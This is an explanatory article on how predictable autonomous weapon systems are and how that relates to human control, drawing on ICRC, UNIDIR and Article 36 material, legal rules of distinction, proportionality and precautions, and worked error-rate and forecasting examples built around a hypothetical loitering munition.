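# Predictability of autonomous weapon systems and its relation to human oversight

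## What is an autonomous weapon, and why does it matter whether it can be predicted?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. This is essentially the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that acts as guardian of the Geneva Conventions, and many states use a similar one. The definition depends only on what the weapon does. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, an ICRC position paper first published in October 2025, describes this process in steps. A person switches the weapon on. Its sensors then measure something in the surroundings, such as heat, shape, speed, weight or a radar signal. Software, or a much simpler mechanism, compares the measurement with a *target profile*, a generalised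 description of a kind of target, such as the infrared signature of one type of military vehicle. When the two match, the weapon strikes.

A weapon can meet this definition without artificial intelligence, or even a computer. A landmine does, because it measures the weight on a plate and its target profile is any weight above a set threshold. The definition also covers the close-in weapon systems that defend warships against missiles, the active protection systems that shoot down rockets before they reach a tank, and some loitering munitions, which are a cross between a missile and a drone and stay in the air over an area until a target appears. A 2017 survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cited in the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), found 49 existing systems that met the definition, among 154 with autonomy in some aspect of targeting.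 The institute did not claim to have found every system, and the survey is now nine years old.

Some people in the debate would prefer a narrower definition that covers only the most worrying weapons, or one that separates "highly automated" from "autonomous" systems. The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) favours a broad definition because many technical experts see no clear difference between the two labels, and because experience with weapons already in service helps explain why some of them are acceptable. The second reason is important for predictability, since these older systems provide most of the evidence about what a predictable autonomous weapon looks like. States agreed on basic elements of a definition in September 2026, according to Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?*, but Anews reported that November that they still disagreed over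 whether to adopt binding rules.

### What falls outside the definition

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon. Software may fly and navigate it, but an operator watches the video, picks the target and decides to fire. A missile that locks on to a tank the gunner has chosen is not one either, even if it takes some time to reach the tank, because the gunner knows what it is heading for.

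Software that only recommends targets, usually called a decision-support system, also falls outside the definition. A much-discussed example is the Israeli army's Lavender, which identified up to 37,000 potential targets in Gaza, according to press reports summarised in Swissinfo's *'We have a unique opportunity to regulate autonomous weapons'* (2024). Such software can be as dangerous as any weapon, and an officer who approves its suggestions in a few seconds may not be exercising much judgement. But the officer knows the particular target before the strike, unlike the user of an autonomous weapon.

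It can be hard to decide whether a weapon used in a real attack was autonomous. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* both relay a New York Times investigation based on accounts from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the specialists who examined the wreckage. By their account, operators sent the drone to a particular petrol station, and onboard software trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks chose what to hit there. Under the ICRC's definition, the more natural reading is that a person chose the place and the machine selected the object, which is enough to make the weapon autonomous. Someone could still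 argue that the petrol station was the target and the software only set the aim point.

The drone never reached the tanks. It failed to clear an apartment building on its approach, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether the recognition software worked, but it shows that predicting the effects of such a weapon requires knowing more than what its software will recognise.

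### Why the law needs someone to foresee the attack

A soldier who fires a guided missile chooses a specific target and when to strike it, whereas a soldier who activates an autonomous weapon sets the conditions under which it will strike and then waits. The second soldier may not know which object will match the target profile, or when or where in the area the strike will happen, and so cannot know who will be nearby. This creates a problem under the law of armed conflict (international humanitarian law), which places duties on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. In an interview with Swissinfo, Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, listed the three central rules as distinction, proportionality and precautions.

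**Distinction** means attacking only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. An object counts as a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying it, in the circumstances of the moment, offers a definite military advantage. Some objects, such as tanks and warships, continuously meet this test by their nature, while others meet it only briefly. A civilian truck that an army borrows to carry troops to the front is a lawful target during the trip and a civilian object again afterwards. People change status even faster, since a soldier who surrenders or is wounded gains protection within seconds. Anyone who activates an autonomous weapon therefore has to foresee both what will match the target profile and whether it will still be a lawful target when the weapon strikes.

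**Proportionality** forbids an attack when the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The attacker must therefore forecast both the harm and the advantage, and both depend on facts that the user of an autonomous weapon may lack. A strike on the same vehicle might harm nobody on an empty road but kill a dozen people outside a market, and the military advantage changes as the battle moves on.

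**Precautions** means taking constant care to spare civilians and doing everything feasible to protect them: verifying the target, choosing the weapon and method that will do the least incidental harm, warning civilians where circumstances allow, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. What is feasible depends on the situation, but a commander needs some idea of what each weapon would do to choose the less harmful one, and of where the danger will fall to plan a warning. The ICRC adds that a built-in safety feature, such as a self-deactivation mechanism, does not satisfy this duty by itself.

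The ICRC holds that the user must foresee enough to be satisfied, at the moment of activation, that every possible strike would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for the whole time the weapon is active. Its argument depends on when an attack begins. Lawyers dispute this, but the ICRC holds that the attack begins at activation. It reasons that only people can make the legal judgements, and no person is making any after activation, so the judgements have to come before. Someone who thinks the attack begins later, when a particular vehicle sets off the strike, has to explain who is assessing its lawfulness at that point.

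No commander has ever known everything about an attack in advance. A civilian can walk into the path of an artillery shell while it is in the air. The ICRC does not ask for certainty, but the user has to account for changes in circumstances that are *reasonably foreseeable*. An autonomous weapon can leave far more uncertainty than a shell. A shell is in flight for a short time towards a point that somebody chose, while an autonomous weapon may be active for hours over many square kilometres. Each extra hour and kilometre adds strikes that the user ought to have considered. For this reason, the ICRC thinks the assessment is possible only under strict limits on targets, area, duration and surroundings, and predictability comes up when states carry out legal reviews of new weapons.

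### Older systems and newer ones

For decades, militaries kept the problem manageable by giving autonomous weapons narrow tasks. In a typical older air defence system, sensors detect an incoming object, and the software triggers the weapon if the object's speed is within a set range and its path fits a set trajectory. An engineer wrote this fixed rule and can inspect it. The system has one task, against targets that hardly resemble anything civilian. It often operates at sea or around a military base, and its crew usually switches on the autonomous mode for limited periods. In 2016 the ICRC concluded that a stationary weapon like this, with a single task in an uncluttered environment, might well be predictable enough for its operator to answer for the results.

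Much of that predictability came from the setting. If a crew put the same gun beside a busy civilian airport, its software would follow the same rule, but the results would be far harder to foresee. Mines have about the simplest mechanism a weapon can have, yet their effects were hard to foresee because armies scattered them where civilians walked. The narrow systems also had accidents, so their record supports calling them only "fairly foreseeable". The ICRC noted in 2019 that air defence weapons have shot down friendly aircraft before an operator could stop them.

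The ICRC's 2016 paper also listed developments that could reduce this predictability: weapons that move over wide areas and so encounter more varied surroundings, weapons that adapt their behaviour to those surroundings, and swarms in which many weapons interact. In November 2026, Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's weapons unit, told the news agency AFP that his main concern was offensive weapons that search for targets (HeadTopics, *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons*). His example was a loitering munition that searches for enemy radars and might dive on one mounted on infrastructure that civilians also use. He thought a warship's missile defence posed a relatively limited risk.

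Statements about how militaries use these weapons quickly go out of date. In 2019 the ICRC wrote that no autonomous weapon in use attacked people without human authorisation. Tom's Hardware reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024. If he is right, the ICRC's 2025 description of current practice, in which autonomous weapons attack objects and not people, was already out of date when it was published.

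Many newer systems also learn their rules from data instead of having developers write them. To teach a system to recognise armoured vehicles through *machine learning*, developers collect a large set of images, typically with a label on each, and run a training procedure that repeatedly adjusts the model's *parameters* (the numbers inside it that turn an image into an output) until its outputs mostly agree with the labels. In most civilian applications, training stops before release, which the ICRC calls off-line learning. This produces a *frozen model*, whose parameters no longer change. In *online learning*, the parameters keep changing while the system is in use, so the model at work next month may not be the one that was tested. One civilian chatbot that kept learning from the public was soon producing extremist remarks. Freezing a model removes this source of surprise, but developers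 still cannot read its rule, because it is spread over all the parameters, and they cannot show the model every scene it will meet.

### A loitering munition over a valley

A hypothetical loitering munition illustrates these points. It has a camera, a small warhead and a learned classifier for armoured vehicles, which the developer trained on labelled images and froze before delivery. A commander believes that enemy armour is moving through a valley. She marks out an area of four kilometres by five, sets a 30-minute limit and has the munition launched. It circles inside the boundary while the classifier scores each object in the camera's view on how closely it resembles an armoured vehicle. If a score passes a fixed threshold, the munition dives on that object. If none does within 30 minutes, it disarms itself.

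When the commander activates the weapon, she knows the boundary, the time limit, the type of target and the size of the warhead, but not which vehicle the munition will strike, in which minute, on which stretch of road, or who will be beside it. This is a favourable case, because armoured personnel carriers and tanks are military objectives by nature, so their legal status should not change within half an hour, and their shape distinguishes them from most civilian traffic. Pickup trucks carrying soldiers would be much harder to distinguish from civilian traffic, and their legal status would be much less stable.

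A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much the boundary and the time limit matter. Suppose that *n* civilian vehicles come into the camera's view and that the classifier mistakes each one for armour with probability *p*. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 0.5% with 5 civilian vehicles in the valley and about 18% with 200. Independence is a generous assumption, because if the local farmers all drive the same model of tracked harvester and the classifier takes it for a tank, it will probably do so every time. The weapon is identical in both cases, but the commander can limit the traffic it encounters by choosing a smaller area, a shorter time or an emptier valley.

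The formula covers only mistaken identity, not cases where the weapon identifies its target correctly but the attack is still unlawful, such as when an armoured vehicle's crew has climbed out to surrender or the vehicle has stopped next to a bus full of refugees. It also treats *p* as known, but the developer can only estimate it from images of certain vehicles, in certain light and from certain angles, and the commander's valley may not look much like those images.

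## What does it mean for an autonomous weapon to be predictable?

People call an autonomous weapon "predictable" when they can answer any one of several questions about it. A commander about to launch a munition over a valley might wonder whether it will mistake civilian vehicles for armoured ones as rarely as it did in trials, which vehicle it will strike today, and who will be hurt when it does. A good answer to one of these questions may not help with the others. *Mystery Machines* (2020), a press release from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), acknowledged that it was still unclear what "predictable" meant for an intelligent system, and announced a study by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel that aimed to clarify this.

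In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, Holland Michel (2020) distinguishes three senses of predictability. *Technical predictability* means that a system performs in use as it did in earlier tests. *Operational predictability* means that people can anticipate what the system will do in a given deployment. *Predictability of effects* means that they can anticipate the consequences of what it does.

A weapon can have one of these kinds of predictability without the others. Suppose the munition's classifier mistakes one civilian vehicle in a thousand for armour, exactly as it did in trials. The munition is then technically predictable, but the commander still doesn't know which armoured vehicle it will strike. She is using it because she doesn't know where the armour is, so some operational unpredictability is part of what makes the munition useful. A War on the Rocks article about "agentic" aircraft,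 which have more freedom than systems that follow pre-programmed rules, urges the US Air Force to train crews to "embrace surprise". The article also calls for a manual that puts probabilities on the risks, so it seems to accept that an aircraft's actions may surprise crews as long as they know the odds of a bad result.

To judge proportionality, a commander needs to foresee an attack's effects, which she can sometimes do without foreseeing the weapon's individual actions. If a valley contains only twenty tanks on open ground, she can't say which one an autonomous munition will hit, but a strike on any of them would have much the same effects. In a town, she might correctly predict which tank it will hit but not foresee that the ammunition inside will explode and bring down the house next door.

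Technical predictability also offers only limited reassurance. Holland Michel (2021) warns in *Known Unknowns*, a later UNIDIR report on data problems, that autonomous systems will not always perform in the real world as they did in testing, and that some of their failures will be inevitable yet impossible to anticipate. For example, a developer may know that about three launches in a hundred will go wrong but be unable to tell in advance which ones.

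### Predictability and reliability

The ICRC (2019) divided the subject differently in a statement to government experts meeting in Geneva that March. It described predictability as knowledge of the consequences of use, and reliability as the likelihood of failure. In a footnote, the ICRC defined predictability more fully as knowledge of how the weapon will function in the circumstances of use and what effects will result. This covers Holland Michel's operational sense and his predictability of effects. The ICRC defined reliability there as knowledge of how consistently the weapon will function as intended, for example without failures or unintended effects.

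The footnote is a little untidy because it defines both reliability and predictability as kinds of knowledge and mentions effects under both. It seems cleaner to treat reliability as a property of the weapon under stated conditions, and predictability as a relation between the weapon and someone trying to foresee what it will do. A munition that fails in 3% of launches has that failure rate even if nobody has measured it, but it is predictable to a commander only when she has good grounds for a forecast. In these terms, technical predictability is a forecast about reliability, namely that the failure rate in use will match the rate in tests.

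According to the ICRC, both properties depend on the weapon's design, its task, the environment, and how the weapon and the environment interact. A manufacturer therefore can't give a weapon a single predictability figure that applies to every task and environment. Tight limits on area, time and surroundings make a weapon more predictable, but the ICRC doubted that they alone would be enough in most real conflicts, because conditions there are so unpredictable.

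### An exact definition

A useful forecast about a weapon says that, under certain conditions, the outcome will be one of a certain set. Call the conditions *C*, the outcome *Y* and the predicted set *S*. The weapon is predictable for a given person, under those conditions and at that level of detail, if she can name *S* before use, has good evidence for her forecast, and

P(*Y* ∈ *S* | *C*) ≥ 1 − ε.

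This means that if she launched the weapon many times under conditions *C*, the outcome would fall inside the predicted set in at least a fraction 1 − ε of the launches. The small number ε is how much risk of a wrong forecast she will accept. The definition does not depend on how confident she feels, since she may feel certain and be wrong.

Predictability depends on the conditions of use as much as on the weapon. With the earlier error rate of one in a thousand and ε set at 1%, the forecast "no civilian vehicle will be mistaken for armour" passes if at most ten civilian vehicles come into view, because the chance of at least one mistake is then just under 1%. With eleven, the chance is about 1.1% and the forecast fails. The same munition is therefore predictable in this respect on a quiet morning but not on market day, so *C* has to include "at most ten civilian vehicles". That condition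 is useful only if the commander can check it at launch.

For learned software, *C* must also include resemblance to the training data. The Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, writes that machine-learning algorithms identify patterns reliably only in surroundings consistent with those they were trained in. It gives the example of an algorithm that has learned to identify human faces in profile against a black background and should not be expected to do anything else.

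A manufacturer can make a prediction about a weapon more reliable by making it less detailed. Suppose it promises that a munition will strike something inside a 20-square-kilometre area within half an hour, or strike nothing. If the boundary and the timer work, this will almost always be true. But the promise covers strikes on a tank, a school bus or a farmhouse, so the commander can't use it to judge whether the attack is lawful. A prediction that the munition "will dive on the lead tank at the bridge at 14:12" would give her nearly all the detail she could want, but it would hardly ever be right. She needs something in between, such as "it will dive on an armoured vehicle on the valley road, at least 300 metres from any house, or disarm itself". This still allows hundreds of possible strikes, but she can consider them all in advance.

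The ICRC's demand that every possible strike be lawful fits this definition. It requires a predicted set *S* that contains only outcomes the commander could lawfully accept, and conditions *C* under which the weapon's outcomes almost never fall outside *S*. A seller can make any weapon "99% predictable" by widening *S* until it includes nearly every outcome, so the percentage is meaningless unless the seller also states *S* and *C*.

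Experiments cannot determine how small ε ought to be. The ICRC said in 2019 that it was hard to identify the point at which low predictability or reliability would make a weapon unlawful, and it asked states what levels they thought the law required. Kate Conroy (2024), in *Spotlight Session on Autonomous Weapons Systems at ICRC 34th International Conference*, expects "predictable enough" to be subjective and to vary with the decision-makers and their military objectives. A navy defending a ship against an incoming missile might accept an error rate that would be intolerable in a town.

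### Predictable to whom?

Predictability also depends on who is making the forecast. A developer who has studied the trial logs may know that the munition's classifier confuses tracked harvesters with tanks, while a commander with only a short manual does not. The same launch is then more predictable to the developer than to the commander. Similarly, a drone may zigzag according to a pseudo-random sequence, which a computer generates from a starting number called a seed. The crew that has the seed can work out every turn in advance, but the gunners trying to shoot the drone down cannot.

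*Predictable artificial intelligence*, a paper by Zhou, Casares and colleagues that first appeared in 2023 and was published in a journal in January 2026, mathematically defines how predictable an AI system's *validity* is. Validity means whether the system's result is correct, safe or otherwise acceptable. Under this definition, predictability depends on the problem the system faces, the system itself, how validity is measured and which predictors are available. A predictor can be a person, a statistical model or the system's own estimate of its confidence.

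A scoring rule measures how accurate forecasts are. A common one is the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The *unpredictability* of a system is the lowest expected score that any predictor in a chosen family can achieve. The same system can have several values of unpredictability, because a richer family, or one with more information, can find patterns that a poorer one misses.

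People can be poor at predicting when AI will succeed. Zhou and colleagues describe experiments by Dreyfuss and Raux in which members of the public forecast an AI system's successes. The participants' average Brier score was about 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time, compared with 0.15 for a well-calibrated predictor. They judged the AI as if it were a person, losing trust when it failed a question they found easy and trusting it too much when it got a hard one right, although neither result revealed much about its strengths. The participants were civilians judging ordinary AI systems, and trained soldiers may well do better with a familiar weapon. The finding is still a reason to ask for users' own forecasts, because a developer's good statistical model is of little use to a commander who never sees its output.

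### Two weapons in the fog

The more predictable of two weapons is not always the more reliable one. In a hypothetical example, two systems each carry out 1,000 engagements, 200 of them in fog. System A makes 100 errors, all in fog. System B makes 30 errors, at a rate of 3% in all weather. The example assumes that these counts reflect the true error rates and that an error is equally bad whichever system makes it.

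| | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Errors in 200 foggy engagements | 100 (50%) | 6 (3%) |
| Errors in 800 clear engagements | 0 | 24 (3%) |
| Overall error rate | 10% | 3% |
| Best Brier score, weather unknown | 0.09 | 0.029 |
| Best Brier score, weather known | 0.05 | 0.029 |
| Best Brier score, clear weather only | 0 | 0.029 |

B is more reliable overall, and a military that had to pick one for use in all weather should pick B. But if commanders refuse to use either weapon in fog, A makes no errors in the remaining 800 engagements, while B still makes 24. The rule prevents all of A's errors because they all happen in fog, which commanders can see. With B, it prevents only six errors, along with 194 engagements that would have gone well.

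A is more predictable than B only in clear weather. Somebody who knows the weather can forecast A's clear engagements perfectly, but in fog A is as likely to fail as to succeed, and that uncertainty gives it a worse score than B over all 1,000 engagements. If A failed every time in fog, it would be less reliable, with 200 errors instead of 100, but perfectly predictable to somebody who knows the weather, and its best score would drop to 0.

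A's advantage also disappears if commanders are bad at spotting fog. Suppose they launch A only when they believe the air is clear, but a fraction *q* of those launches run into fog. A errs in half of the launches that meet fog, so its error rate exceeds B's 3% once *q* passes 6%. An enemy who learns of the rule can also exploit it by moving in fog, when A stays on the ground.

Zhou and colleagues use a similar example with six imaginary self-driving cars that all perform equally well on average (62.5%). For some of the cars, fog or bends in the road largely determine which journeys go badly, so a passenger who knows the route and the weather can decide whether to set off. For two of the cars, knowing the route and the weather doesn't help. The useful thing to know about an imperfect system is its *validity envelope*, the conditions under which forecasters expect it to work. The paper's earlier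 version, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines the envelope as the largest set of situations in which expected performance stays above one threshold and forecast error stays below another. Barring A from operating in fog confines it to such an envelope.

A military using this definition would need to be careful, because both thresholds apply to averages over the whole set. If the required success rate were 95% and the limit on forecast error were loose enough, A's envelope could contain all 800 clear engagements plus 88 foggy ones. The average would still be just above 95%, although A would fail in half of the foggy engagements. The definition in terms of *S* and *C* has the same weakness. A works 90% of the time when averaged over all weather, but that figure would badly mislead a commander operating in fog. It would be safer to require the standard to hold in every recognisable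 kind of condition.

B's errors are unpredictable to someone who looks only at the weather, but they might all happen when the sun is low or when the target is next to a metal fence. According to the 2023 paper, some things look unpredictable until a new method or more thought finds the pattern. Statisticians call this kind of uncertainty *epistemic* because more information would reduce it, while *aleatoric* uncertainty is randomness that no information removes. If an engineer discovered that low sun caused all of B's errors, a simple rule would make B as safe as A, and B could also fly in fog. Until then, B's 3% error rate is an example of Holland Michel's known unknowns.

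### Is it enough to predict success?

Zhou and colleagues set a modest target because they think it is usually impossible, and often unnecessary, to predict everything an AI system will do. A passenger, for example, doesn't need to know each turn of the steering wheel, only whether the car will arrive safely. The 2023 version of their paper included a *prediction horizon*, the time between the forecast and the event, in its main definition. The journal version moved it to an appendix for simplicity. *PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for language models, adapts their definition to single cases. An assessor looks at one input and gives the probability that the model's output will be valid. The military equivalent would be a forecast for one launch in a particular valley on a particular afternoon, with a horizon of up to 30 minutes.

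Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, ask a broader question: "what will an AI system do?" They consider a system predictable to the extent that someone can answer this when it is deployed. They call the failure to answer it the *predictability problem*, and stress that it covers correct outcomes as well as incorrect ones. Even a system with no design errors could produce results that are formally correct but unwanted and unforeseeable at deployment. For example, the munition might strike a tank displayed in a town square as a war memorial. The classifier would have correctly identified a tank, and its designers might count the strike as a success.

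A suitable definition of predictability for a weapon requires less than predicting every action but more than predicting "success". Some actions, such as which way the munition circles, don't matter to anyone on the ground, but a forecast of success alone is too little for planning a warning or judging proportionality. Zhou and colleagues' method can accommodate such a definition if validity means something like "hits an armoured vehicle in enemy use, with no civilians within 200 metres" instead of "hits a tank". By that measure, the strike on the memorial is a failure, and forecasters have to allow for it. Taddeo and colleagues' question is a useful check on the choice of measure, because a developer could get excellent scores by forecasting something that matters very little.

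"The time of deployment" is also ambiguous for a weapon. It could mean when the army issues the munition to a unit or when the commander launches it. By launch, the commander knows much more, including the weather and what reconnaissance has found on the road. A weapon that wasn't predictable when issued may therefore be predictable enough for a particular launch. A weapon that was predictable when issued may also become less so, if the army tested it for open country and the commander has to use it in a city.

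None of these definitions makes predictability good in itself. Zhou and colleagues illustrate this with software that sorts consumer complaints into five departments. A version that is always right and a version that is always wrong are equally predictable, because an observer can say in advance whether the answer will be correct. Conroy argues that humans planned some of the most shocking harm to civilians involving AI in current conflicts, and that the AI did exactly as they asked. Better forecasts would not have protected those civilians, since the decision-makers already foresaw the results.

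### Foreseeing what a weapon will do without knowing why

*Understandability* is how well a person can grasp why a system behaves as it does. Military discussions often mention it alongside predictability. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) lists both, along with explainability, interpretability and reliability, among the things people mean when they ask for "transparency". A system can be understandable without being predictable, or the reverse, but the two are easy to confuse because we often learn to predict a machine by understanding it.

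AI researchers can often predict a system's behaviour without understanding how it works. Zhou and colleagues studied the AnimalAI Olympics, a competition in which software agents attempted navigation tasks. A statistical model that knew only which agent was playing and the size, distance and vertical position of the reward forecast success with a Brier score of 0.154, where lower is better. A model that used every recorded feature of the task scored 0.148, while extrapolating the overall success rate scored 0.248. These forecasts required no knowledge of how the agents worked. Similarly, a commander with records of several hundred launches in similar valleys might forecast the next one well, even if nobody could explain how the weapon's classifier distinguishes a tank from a truck.

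The landmine is the reverse case, since its mechanism is simple but its effects are hard to foresee. Random behaviour can also make a fully understood system hard to predict, even without the complications of an outside environment. If a drone turns left at each junction with a 70% chance and right with a 30% chance, its designer understands the rule completely, yet the best possible forecast of the next turn still has an average Brier score of 0.21. According to Zhou and colleagues, explainable AI is used to account for an outcome after it has happened, while the aim of predictable AI is to foresee it, if possible before anyone runs the system.

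Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, would object to separating understanding from predictability so sharply. In its podcast on the subject, it argues that people need a sufficient understanding of a system because without it "we will lose predictability". Its *'Explicability' as a way to secure accountability* also describes opacity as a barrier to understanding and therefore to predicting outcomes. The AnimalAI result is evidence against this as a general rule, but those forecasters worked on tasks from the same competition as their data, whereas a commander may have to launch a weapon somewhere unlike any place in her records.

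Article 36 has a strong case there. Suppose all of the munition's several hundred launches took place in summer, and it now has to work in snow. The commander can tell from the records alone that the conditions are new, but not whether the change matters. If she also knows that the classifier relies heavily on the contrast between a dark hull and pale ground, she has some basis for predicting how it will perform in snow, and for suspecting that tanks painted white will be a problem. Understanding the classifier helps people decide which conditions belong in *C*. That understanding has to be accurate, because a plausible but false explanation could make her more confident and less often right. Experiments are needed to determine whether the explanations that software offers help operators.

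Some lawyers ask whether foreseeing the outcome is enough, even when the forecasts are good. The first of ten questions in an article from the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) is whether an AI process can count as discriminating if nobody can explain its outcome. Under the definitions used here, whether a weapon will strike only lawful targets is a question about predictability and reliability, so a good track record under stated conditions could answer it without an explanation. Someone who still insists on an explanation must either doubt that the record will carry over to the next attack or think that the people responsible for an attack owe others a reason for each strike. Better evidence could resolve that doubt, but accurate forecasts would not provide the reason for a strike.

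## Is predictability a separate thing from human control?

Diplomats and campaigners often ask for predictability and human control together, but different people provide them. Developers and testers do most of the work on predictability before an army receives the weapon, and their evidence is test data. Commanders and operators exercise control, and the evidence for it is who may order a launch, what they have to check first, what the screen shows them, and whether the abort button works.

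Engineers can also improve predictability and control separately. Suppose the loitering munition in the valley has no radio link, so the commander can't stop it after launch. If engineers add a video link and an abort button, she can cancel a strike, but the classifier still makes as many mistakes. If they instead halve the classifier's error rate, she can better forecast what the munition will do but still can't cancel a strike.

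The distinction between predictability and human control is useful after an accident, when investigators need to know whether the weapon did something its users could not have expected or whether someone could have stopped a foreseeable strike and didn't. These failures need different fixes, such as improving a classifier that mistakes harvesters for tanks or giving a crew the authority to abort.

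### Four combinations

If predictability and control are separate, a weapon should be able to have both, either one alone, or neither. Examples of all four are easy to find, at least if "control" means supervision while the weapon is running.

A gun that shoots down rockets over a military base is fairly predictable, because few other things in the sky move like a rocket. It is also under a fair amount of human control, because a crew watches it constantly and can switch it off. According to the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), however, some of these weapons fire faster than a person can react, so the crew may only be able to switch the weapon off after a bad strike, in time to prevent the next one.

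A weapon can also be predictable when nobody can recall it. Suppose the commander sends the munition without a radio link against a column of tanks on a desert road, ten minutes' flight away, with no civilian traffic for miles. She can foresee the effects well, but she cannot call off the attack.

Conversely, a weapon can be unpredictable but still under human control. For example, a munition's classifier might give different answers as the light changes, causing it to dive at tanks, sheds and haystacks. Its operators have little idea what it will attack next, but they watch the video constantly and cancel every dive they don't want.

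Once laid, an anti-personnel mine is outside human control and its effects are unpredictable. The soldier who laid it cannot control when it explodes or who sets it off, and it stays active indefinitely unless it has a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism. In its 2019 report, the ICRC distinguished *narrow* predictability, which is knowing the process by which a system works, from *broad* predictability, which is knowing the outcome of using it. Mines are predictable only in the narrow sense.

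These examples separate predictability from supervision, but supervision is only part of human control. The commander who attacked the desert column chose the target, the road and the hour, so she had considerable control even though she couldn't recall the munition. But someone can predict a weapon's behaviour without having any control over it. If her intelligence officers stole the test logs of an enemy munition, she might forecast its behaviour as well as its owners could, yet she would have no influence over it.

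Cases of control without any foresight are harder to find. Even the erratic munition, which is unpredictable over half an hour, can be supervised only because its operators can predict what it will do over a few seconds. The ICRC notes that supervising a robot generally requires knowing how it will behave in the near future, because otherwise the supervisor can't judge when to step in. If a dive lasts eight seconds, the operators must be able to tell after three or four where the munition is heading. If it swerved at random in the last second, the abort button would be nearly useless.

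### Predictability as part of control

The campaign group Article 36 (2016), which coined the phrase *meaningful human control over individual attacks*, treats predictability as one of the things that control consists of. It starts from two premises. Most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever, and a person who simply presses "fire" when a computer indicates a target, without understanding what is going on, isn't in control in any substantial sense. Article 36 then proposes four elements of control:

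- technology that is predictable, reliable and transparent
- accurate information for the user about the outcome sought, the technology and the context
- timely human judgement and action, with the potential to intervene in time
- accountability to a certain standard

Predictability is on the list because it links a commander's intent to the likely outcome. If she wants to destroy tanks but can't tell whether the munition will hit tanks or tractors, launching it is a gamble. She can decide whether to launch it, but she has little control over the result. On this view, someone who says she has full control over an unpredictable weapon is describing only her authority to launch it.

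Article 36 concludes that, in any given environment, a larger area or a longer period of operation makes the weapon less predictable and so reduces human control. A large area of sea may still be easier to understand than a small area of land. Article 36 suggests that time might matter because people and objects may enter or leave the area in ways that nobody could anticipate, or because the commander's intentions may have changed since she began the attack.

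The first reason fits the argument well, but the second is better evidence that predictability and control are separate. Suppose a ceasefire begins ten minutes after launch, and the munition then dives on an armoured vehicle on the valley road, exactly as the commander forecast. She no longer wants the strike but can't prevent it. She has lost control even though the weapon behaved predictably, and a better classifier would not have helped.

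A large operation can also be predictable overall without human control over each strike. Suppose an army launches 1,000 munitions in a campaign and 3% of launches go wrong, independently of each other. The total number of bad launches will be between 20 and 40 about 95% of the time, so headquarters can forecast it quite well without considering any of the places where the failures happen. That forecast doesn't replace a person's judgement about a particular place. Article 36 fears that autonomy will encourage militaries to treat ever larger operations as one "attack". A large operation might then look acceptable because of its expected overall results, even though some individual strikes break the law. This is why the group asks for control over individual attacks.

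The ICRC has described the relationship between predictability and human control in more than one way. In its formal position, it referred to "difficulties in anticipating and limiting" the effects of autonomous weapons, and called this a loss of human control (ICRC, 2021). Anticipating effects is a matter of predictability, while limiting them is control in the everyday sense, so the ICRC was treating a failure of either as a loss of control. It was more careful in its 2018 ethics report, which described predictability and reliability as ways of connecting human agency and intent with the consequences of an attack, but added that they don't necessarily settle the ethical questions. A weapon might attack enemy soldiers very predictably without any human deciding that these particular people should die. A soldier looking at the same people can decide not to shoot even when the law would allow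 it.

The ethics report has some evidence that this is a separate worry for many people. In a 2017 master's thesis, Ilse Verdiesen surveyed members of the American public and staff of the Dutch defence ministry about autonomous weapons and human-operated drones. A lack of respect for human dignity was one of the main objections to the autonomous weapons, even when the drones had the same consequences. If people objected only because autonomous weapons are unpredictable, making the consequences the same should have removed most of the objection. This evidence is at most suggestive, because respondents may not have fully accepted that the consequences would be the same, and the ministry's staff rated the two kinds of weapon as equally "fair".

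### Three kinds of control measure

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) gives a practical account of how predictability and control are related. The study, a joint project of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, drew on a 2019 workshop at which experts worked through fictional but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. It sorts control measures into limits on the weapon's parameters of use, controls on the environment, and human–machine interaction. According to the study, all three can reduce, or at least compensate for, the unpredictability that autonomy introduces.

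"Reduce" and "compensate" are different jobs. A measure reduces unpredictability if it lets the commander make a better forecast before launch. It compensates if it gives somebody a way to respond when the forecast turns out to be wrong. Applied to the munition in the valley, the measures look like this:

| Kind of measure | Example in the valley | Effect on the forecast at launch | Effect on the power to intervene |
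| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on the weapon | Armoured vehicles only; small boundary; short timer | Rules out many possible strikes | None |
| Controls on the environment | Roadblocks and warnings that keep civilian traffic out | Makes the expected conditions more likely to hold | None |
| Human–machine interaction | Video link, trained operator, abort button | Improves it only if the commander can predict what the operator will do | Creates it |

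An automatic fail-safe, such as disarming when the munition leaves its boundary, is one of the limits on the weapon. It stops some bad strikes without anyone having to notice them, but it responds only to events its designers anticipated.

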